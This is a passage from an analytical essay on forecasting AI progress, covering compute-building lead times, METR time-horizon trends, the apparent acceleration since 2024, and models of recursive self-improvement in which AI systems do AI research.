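OpenAI's projection was a plan, and physical limits could slow the growth of computing power even if the company kept raising its budget. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer to build, as the table shows.

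| What a developer needs | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

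Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. Investors could save time by paying for a thousandfold increase at once, but this would be very expensive if the returns disappointed. Edelman and Ho expect them to expand in stages instead, checking how each stage pays off before starting the next, so longer lead times slow every stage. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

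Companies can shorten lead times if they are rushed enough. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be much smaller than its main estimate but still expects a slowdown.

Epoch's argument is about a developer's total computing power, not the size of its largest training run. Developers could keep increasing training runs fivefold a year for a year or two by diverting computing power from other uses. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, this would help less than it seems, because developers would run fewer experiments and their algorithms would improve more slowly.

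A more recent forecast also assumes a slowdown, but a gradual one. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030, and that its annual growth then falls to 25% by 2058. If task length grows as fast as computing power, it would double about every nine months until 2029, once a year in 2030 and only every three years by 2058.

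None of these forecasts has yet been properly tested by a slowdown in the growth of computing. Computing has grown steadily for most of the period METR covers, and even under OpenAI's projection it will grow at close to the old rate until 2028. When growth does slow, the test will be fair if the cause is the time it takes to build factories and power plants, and not investors' disappointment with AI.

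### Other inputs

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker count only computing, but staff, training data and spending have also grown rapidly. When they add staff, halving the growth of computing still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, but that assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year, closer to the pace at some other leading companies, the reduction by the same equation would be less than 40%. A company that cuts back on computing will probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the reduction back towards 50%.

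More importantly, leaving out labour means the original model can't show AI systems speeding up progress by doing AI research. If they begin to do so, they could add to the research input without any growth in computing, but in the model labour has no effect on algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say they exclude this possibility by assumption. Their forecast is therefore valid only until AI labour starts to affect progress, and it provides no evidence about when that will happen.

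### A task as a series of steps

Even if computing explains the trend, the model doesn't show how more computing power makes longer tasks possible. Oliver Sourbut suggests that time horizons mostly reflect how many steps an AI system can get through, rather than time itself. A task that takes people longer usually has more steps, and the system has to complete all of them. He builds on *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which Toby Ord models METR's data as if AI systems had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task.

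If a system fails at each step with probability f, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − f)^n. The number of steps at which this equals 50% is

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − f) ≈ 0.69/f.

With a failure rate of 2% per step, the 50% horizon is about 34 steps, and with a rate of 1% it is about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so a horizon that doubles every seven months means the failure rate halves every seven months. Steady gains in reliability can therefore lead to exponential growth in task length, without any sudden change in what AI systems can do.

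Sourbut's best guess is that failure rates fall because systems have seen more examples of similar steps. If the failure rate halves whenever the relevant training data quadruples, then task length is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.5, and it grows exponentially as long as the data does. He is unsure of this part, and he again infers the power law between data and failures from two trends.

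The explanation based on data partly overlaps with the one based on computing, because developers increasingly produce training data by having AI systems practise tasks, which uses a lot of computing power. If relevant data matters most, practice at programming will do little for medical research or for controlling robots, and horizons in those fields will grow more slowly however much computing power developers have. If total computing power matters most, horizons should lengthen together across fields. Comparing fields in which data has grown at different speeds would help decide between the two explanations.

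The assumption of a constant failure rate fits METR's data only roughly. It implies that the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times as long. Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty, so an AI system may be nearly certain to complete one and have almost no chance at another. Nguyen and Fithian's findings are harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, a system that completes half of all eight-minute tasks should complete 84% of two-minute tasks but only 7% of 30-minute ones. In their analysis, difficulty hardly changes over that range. The time a task takes people is therefore at best a rough measure of how many of its steps AI systems find hard.

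### Does each doubling get easier?

A constant exponent means that every doubling of task length requires the same percentage increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, allows each doubling to require a smaller percentage increase than the one before. It starts from METR's trend and estimates when horizons will be long enough for an "automated coder", a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It also accounts for limits on the growth of computing power and staff, and for the speed-up from AI systems that help with research.

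The argument for easier doublings, which Kwa and colleagues also make, starts with a hypothetical AI system that could complete every task human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate. No task would be too long for such a system, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, task length must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

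A small, steady fall in difficulty is enough to make the horizon infinite with a finite amount of compute. With a γ of 0.45, doubling task length once takes about 2.2 doublings of effective compute. If each later doubling of task length takes 10% fewer doublings of compute than the one before, infinitely many of them take a total of 2.2/0.1, or 22, doublings of compute. The horizon would then become infinite after a roughly four-million-fold increase in effective compute, whereas under the power law the same increase would lengthen it only about a thousandfold.

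One reader of the AI Futures Project objected that even a superintelligent AI is a finite system, so its horizon could grow from ten years to a thousand and beyond but would always be finite. In the step-by-step model, this is correct if each step carries some risk of irreparable failure. But a system that can notice and repair its mistakes may have no such risk, in which case it need not be less likely to succeed at longer tasks. The argument for an infinite horizon is therefore sound if AI systems eventually match experts at everything. But it is little help in predicting when the curve should start to bend, which could be long after AI has automated coding.

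The past data don't help much. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fits the trend well, while a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, fits poorly. But a curve that bends only slightly would look almost the same as an exponential over the period they studied, and they thought that fitting one to 12 leading models would more likely mislead than help.

Yet the choice has a large effect on the forecasts. Kwa reports in his 2026 research note for METR that changing this assumption can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found a smaller effect with his own settings. Replacing his preferred curve with a pure exponential delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. If horizons double every four months, as they have more recently, the forecast is 2030 even with a pure exponential.

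The task length required of an automated coder matters less. The AI Futures Project reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability. A threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if time horizons double every four months.

Easier doublings would also shorten the delays that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast. They note that their estimates of these delays are too low if returns to effective compute are diminishing and too high if returns are increasing. Their Llama and Qwen data lean slightly towards diminishing returns, whereas the AI Futures Model assumes increasing returns. This is weak evidence, because these models have short horizons compared with an automated coder. But it means the case for easier doublings depends on a theory about much more capable systems, with little support from direct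 comparisons of models trained with different amounts of computing.

Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the question, and he leaves them out of his own model. He also assumes that capabilities can't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. In his model, AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032, even though computing power grows more slowly after 2029. His model differs from the one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker mainly in that AI systems contribute labour to the research.

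## The faster AI trend since 2024

AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before, which provides a test of Eth's explanation. If output grows r times as fast as cumulative research input, a faster trend requires either faster growth in input or a higher r.

### How large the change is

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon under the old and new task sets.

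| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full series since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold growth. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. The trend also sped up with the old tasks, but by less. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and those tasks matter most for estimating recent models.

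Part of the faster trend since 2024 is also recovery from a slow year. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4o came out 14 months later with a horizon of five or six minutes, whereas the long-run trend would have given about 16. A line fitted from 2024 therefore starts from a low point, which makes it steeper.

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated its recent estimates by varying amounts. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9 hours, the figure listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At the recent pace, that cut equals less than two weeks of progress, so the correction doesn't remove the acceleration. Later estimates of the doubling time, including the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), are closer to four months than three.

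The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar change. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Five points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of about 7.5 and 4 months. The agreement with METR is reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so a bias towards those subjects would affect both.

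Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the change more carefully. It fits eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability. The measures are the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The paper evaluates each curve by using only earlier data to predict the next six months.

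On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine the new rate precisely.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests this is because recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of trend would be hard to detect. The safest conclusion is that AI progress roughly doubled in speed on tasks a computer can check, and that nobody has shown the same for other tasks.

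### What happened to the inputs

If r stays at 1, shortening the doubling time from 196 days to four months would require cumulative research input to grow eightfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Yearly input would also have to jump by about 60% at the start, because the accumulated total responds slowly. No public data series shows such a change in 2024.

The best-documented input is training computation, which grew four- to fivefold a year for the leading models. However, companies have become more secretive, and there seem to be no reliable public estimates for the closed models that led the field in 2026. At the companies with available figures, staff numbers have grown between 1.6-fold and threefold a year, with no obvious change in the growth rate in 2024.

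Revenue growth did speed up. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Revenue pays for computing and researchers, so it is a reasonable stand-in for research input. But OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's growth had sped up. The rise also came after AI models had started improving faster, so it looks more like a result of that improvement than a cause.

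The two inputs most likely to have surged in 2024 have no consistent public record. They are the computing used for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and the computing a model uses when it answers. The latter grew because reasoning models write out their reasoning at length.

A surge in reinforcement learning can have a much smaller effect on total training computation. Suppose a company starts by using 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If computation for pretraining grows fourfold a year and computation for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold, the two are equal after two years. Total training computation is then only about twice what it would have been with the original 1% share, but computation for reinforcement learning has grown 1,600-fold. An analyst would therefore see a small acceleration in input when counting all training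 computation, but an enormous one when counting only reinforcement learning.

### A one-off gain or a lasting change?

If the surge in reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, the trend should be temporary. Companies could quickly multiply the computing they used for reinforcement learning because they started with so little. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. By mid-2025, some observers thought xAI had used almost as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. If the surge was the cause, time horizons should go back to doubling about every seven months, though from a higher level. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they would be about 11 times as long as after two years of doubling every seven months, and that lead would remain.

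Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have raised the power law's exponent, r, whereas the first explanation keeps r constant and adds a surge of input. If models now learn skills from practice that they could not learn by predicting text, each doubling of computing might produce a larger improvement than before, and progress would stay fast even after the surge ended.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing, attributes most of the recent gains to models using more computing for each answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has challenged this. If Ord is right, part of the trend is not technological progress in Eth's sense, because the computing used to produce an answer is a running cost, not research. A model that completes tasks twice as long by using ten times as much computing has become more capable but not more efficient. The trend should also slow once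 customers will not pay for longer answers.

METR's data can't settle this dispute. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, researchers check whether each model had a large enough budget for its attempts. The horizons therefore show what a model can do with ample computing, and the trend might be slower if models were compared at equal cost. Epoch notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so its comparison of reasoning models with others cannot separate their effects.

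#### Did progress speed up before reasoning models?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch estimates that the trend in its index changed in April, five months earlier, and some fits to METR's data put the change in February or March. If the trend changed before reasoning models existed, they can't have caused the change.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the estimated date of the break depends on the shape of the fitted line. The usual method joins two straight lines at a hinge, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Suppose reasoning models also brought an immediate jump of three points in September 2024. Extended backwards, the new line would meet the old one 3/(14 − 6) of a year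 earlier, or about four and a half months. A hinged line would therefore put the break in late April, even though the change happened in September.

Epoch's comparison of eight curves found both a jump and a steeper slope, so this probably explains at least part of the gap. Estimates of when the acceleration began also vary. Epoch AI estimates that METR's horizon accelerated by only 40%, starting in October 2024, after the first reasoning models. When an analyst repeatedly removed a fifth of METR's data and refitted the hinge, the break usually fell in early or mid-2024 but occasionally as early as the start of 2023.

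Reinforcement learning may also have started to help before it produced models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time, so some people suspected that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not published enough about the training to confirm this. The timing of the faster trend is therefore much weaker evidence against an explanation based on reinforcement learning than against one based only on visible reasoning.

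### The record for 2026

Each explanation implies something different about progress in 2026.

| Explanation | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One-off gain from reinforcement learning | A return towards seven-month doublings, in 2026 or 2027 |
| Lasting new method | Continued doublings about every four months |
| More computing per answer | Slower progress as the cost of each task rises |
| Measurement | Fast progress on benchmarks but not in ordinary work |

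METR's time horizons are little help in telling whether AI's horizon is doubling every seven months or every four. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is 12 hours, about twice the previous leader's. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours, so the apparent jump could be a statistical artefact. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, doubling every seven months would give about six hours by February, and doubling every four months would give about seven and a half. Both are within the interval.

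The 80% horizons raise further doubts about that jump. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours soon afterwards. That is 2.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 in well under a year, faster than the four-month trend, but it depends on a single model. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had published no newer horizons by early October.

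The Epoch index is more informative. By September 2026, it had risen steadily at 14 points a year for two years after the first reasoning models. If the faster trend had been a brief surge, the index should have started to slow towards its old rate of 6 to 8 points a year. It hadn't, which favours a lasting method over a one-off gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some supporters of the one-off explanation didn't expect a slowdown until 2027, and AI help with research could have offset one.

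Anthropic's internal results suggest even faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's data. On the company's own version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the assessment's main measurement, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimates that progress has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, so this acceleration comes on top of the one in 2024.

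METR's result depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progress at the old rate. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The finding is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic did not slow down, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole sped up again.

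Some evidence in 2026 also supported the measurement explanation. Naam examined data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that their researchers give to AI systems. He found that the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

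Much of this gap is expected, because experts who know a project can work up to ten times as fast as the people METR uses to time its tasks. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Researchers may have given better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some progress, and four months is a short period. Still, slower growth is what we would expect if the acceleration were mostly limited to tasks with clear answers.

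### Can the power-law explanation fail?

A defender of the power law can choose among inputs after seeing the result. The growth of training computation didn't change enough in 2024 to explain the faster trend, so if that is the input, r must have risen. If the input is reinforcement learning, r could have stayed constant or even fallen. Revenue growth would fit an acceleration that came later. Since the candidate inputs grew from 1.6-fold to tenfold or more a year, at least one will probably match any trend in output with a plausible r.

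The debate over METR's assessment has already followed this pattern. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training computation, and judged that most of it was caused by AI help with research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Sceptics then pointed to broader measures of input. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, describes their argument that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its capabilities. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

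Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the most specific version. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if only labour grows, but twice as much if computing for experiments doubles too. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing, and that counting this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His point is reasonable, because final training runs use only a small part of a company's research computing, so ruling out training computation leaves most of it unexamined. But his conclusion requires knowing how fast Anthropic's research computing grew, not only that the company had a reason to expand it.

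These arguments may be legitimate, since some inputs measure research better than others and a new method can make an old measure obsolete. The problem is choosing an input because it fits. If an explanation could have accommodated a slowdown in 2026 as easily as continued fast growth, neither outcome supports it.

A version of the power-law explanation can be tested if it specifies its input and exponent in advance, and one such version has predicted poorly. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the input is research computing, and task length grows at about the same rate as that input. If computing had continued to grow 3.6-fold a year, task length would have grown 13-fold in two years. Doubling every four months, it grows 64-fold. Unless research computing sped up unnoticed, the exponent changed, and a forecaster who had relied on it in early 2024 would have been wrong by a factor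 of five.

If reinforcement learning was a young field with little accumulated research, that low starting total would have boosted progress at first, but the boost would mostly fade after three doublings of yearly spending. That would take only a year if spending on reinforcement learning doubled every four months. The index followed a straight line for two years, which doesn't fit an explanation based on a low starting total alone. Spending would also have had to keep growing unusually fast.

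Companies could test this by publishing how much computing they used each quarter for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. METR saw such data at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

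## AI systems that do AI research

In the cases so far, most of the growth in research input came from outside the technology. Chip makers hired more engineers, for example, and AI companies bought more computers. If AI systems do AI research, better software also increases research input. A power law then no longer leads naturally to exponential growth.

### When better software does more research

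Eth and Davidson study the simplest case, in which AI systems have taken over all research on AI software and the amount of hardware is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input, I, is therefore proportional to the level of the software, A. Substituting I = cA into the Jones law of motion gives

growth rate of A = θ × (cA)^λ / A^β = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

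The returns to research are r = λ/β. If r is below 1, the exponent λ − β is negative and growth slows as software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth accelerates, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling it can run four. The pace of progress after that depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

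| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty rises faster than the number of researchers, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 2/(1 − 0.75), or eight months. Eth and Davidson don't expect this to continue indefinitely, and they assume that r would fall as software approached physical limits. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

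With λ = 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The two cases in the table correspond to an r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months even though progress is slowing. With r = 3, each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the one before. After the same first month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the total time converges to about 81 days.

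These calculations leave out duplicated effort, which would make λ less than 1. The threshold would still be r = 1, but progress would speed up or slow down more gently. With r = 3 and λ = 0.5, for instance, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, instead of 63%.

The one-month starting point is based on a guess about how much research AI systems could do once they could handle every part of AI research. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware used to train a leading AI system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. They suggested that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. But the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. In that case,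 ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing software progress with the growth of human research. Eth and Davidson start with estimates for computer vision and four other kinds of software, and most of these estimates are above 1. They raise the estimate for two reasons. Some improvements, such as running models faster, multiply the gains from better training methods, which might as much as double r. New capabilities that measures of efficiency don't capture might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

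Neither adjustment is a measurement, and some of the evidence behind them is weak. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement rate of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. The 28% is Sherry and Thompson's figure for problems with a billion items. Their figure for a thousand items is 6%, which would put r just below 1. Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely much on their estimate for algorithms in general. They also note that the computer vision estimate is based on how efficiently a program can be trained, while their example depends on how efficiently it runs.

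They lower their guess to between about 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and good ideas might run out faster. At the bottom of this range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 71% as long. They think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, which seems fair given that the threshold is near the middle of the range.

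All of this assumes a power law, and Eth and Davidson admit that a mistake here could turn their analysis "on its head". If returns are logarithmic instead, each doubling of cumulative research adds a fixed amount to the software's level, so doubling that level requires squaring the total amount of research. The same growing team of AI researchers would take 2 months to go from 2 papers to 4, another 6 months to reach 16, and another 60 to reach 256. Progress would slow down sharply whatever the size of the fixed gain. It is hard to tell from past data whether returns follow a power law or are logarithmic, but the difference matters far more once AI does the research.

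### Experiments and training time

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, researchers with fixed hardware could run many more experiments of that kind. Better software helps with experiments that aim for a fixed level of performance, but not with those that have to be as large as the biggest training run, because hardware limits how many of those anyone can run.

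Their second reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. This is only a partial answer, because predicting how a known method will perform is probably easier than discovering which new method works best at a large scale. They also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments by catching mistakes beforehand and stopping unpromising runs early. How far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power is still in dispute.

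*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, gives an extreme example of what could go wrong. Suppose capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where T is training computation and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone adds more computing, even if AI systems keep inventing better algorithms. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but a milder version would still make r lower with fixed hardware than past data suggest.

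Training time is a separate obstacle. The largest models take months to train, which would slow progress if each generation could design only a slightly better successor. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. Developers might also improve models without retraining them, for example by giving them better tools and instructions.

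If training runs keep getting shorter by the same proportion, their total length is finite, so training would delay an explosion without preventing it. If runs can't get shorter than, say, a week, and each generation is at most twice as good as the last, software can at most double every week, which would be extremely fast but still exponential growth rather than an explosion. Shortening runs also uses up efficiency gains that could have made the next AI researchers better. Eth and Davidson accept that r might not stay above 1 if developers had to keep shortening runs.

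*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explicitly includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity. This delay covers the whole development process, so slow testing or deployment could hold back progress even if training became very fast.

### When AI does part of the research

AI systems have not taken over AI research, so the immediate question is how much a partial contribution speeds it up. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises research input by m%. Full automation with fixed hardware corresponds to m = 1. The condition for growth to accelerate without any outside help then changes from r > 1 to

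r × m > 1.

Below that threshold, AI can still make a large difference. If people and computers from outside the loop keep adding to research input at rate g, the Jones law of motion implies that software eventually grows at

r × g / (1 − r × m).

With r × m = 0.5, growth is eventually twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and with r × m = 0.9 it is ten times as fast. In both cases growth is still exponential and depends on the outside inputs. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal without crossing the threshold.

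Cunningham and colleagues break the strength of this loop into three parts. The first is r, which they put at 1. The second is how much algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate, from the relation between training computation and the index, that doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The third is how much the index raises research productivity. Each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

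Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that last part, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

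The result is sensitive to both r and the productivity figure. The table shows r × m for several combinations, and the loop sustains itself when this product is above 1. The other two values of r reflect slower and faster estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

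Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Research needs computing as well as labour, so making engineers four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold. These points make the high value in the table unlikely.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 3% and the last eight by 15%, the total gain would be almost fourfold. The average would still be about 9% per point, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain per point is probably rising, so their calculation is a better guide to the past two years than to the next year.

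An acceleration could, however, stop soon after it started, because AI may speed up only some parts of model training and the others would hold back progress. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing, cutting one's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

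An acceleration could also be limited to abilities that help with AI research. AI systems might get much better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at tasks that need unusual data or judgement. Measured algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while the wider economy changed far less.

The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in money for computers and data, which improve AI further, even if no AI system does any research. Eth suggested a similar mechanism to explain why research input grows. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither would alone. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly, because data centres take time to build.

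### Reports from inside the companies

The most detailed figures on AI's part in research come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

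The scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, comes from Epoch AI. In its own first attempt at such ratings, Epoch AI divided an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

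The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. To make research four times as fast, people and AI together would also have to do the remaining 74% about three times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

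Staff surveys measure the effect on productivity more directly, but people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, criticising its sample size and framing, among other things. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

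Other company figures suggest that AI's contribution is growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's finding that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase partly reflects a low starting point. It also measures computing use rather than research results.

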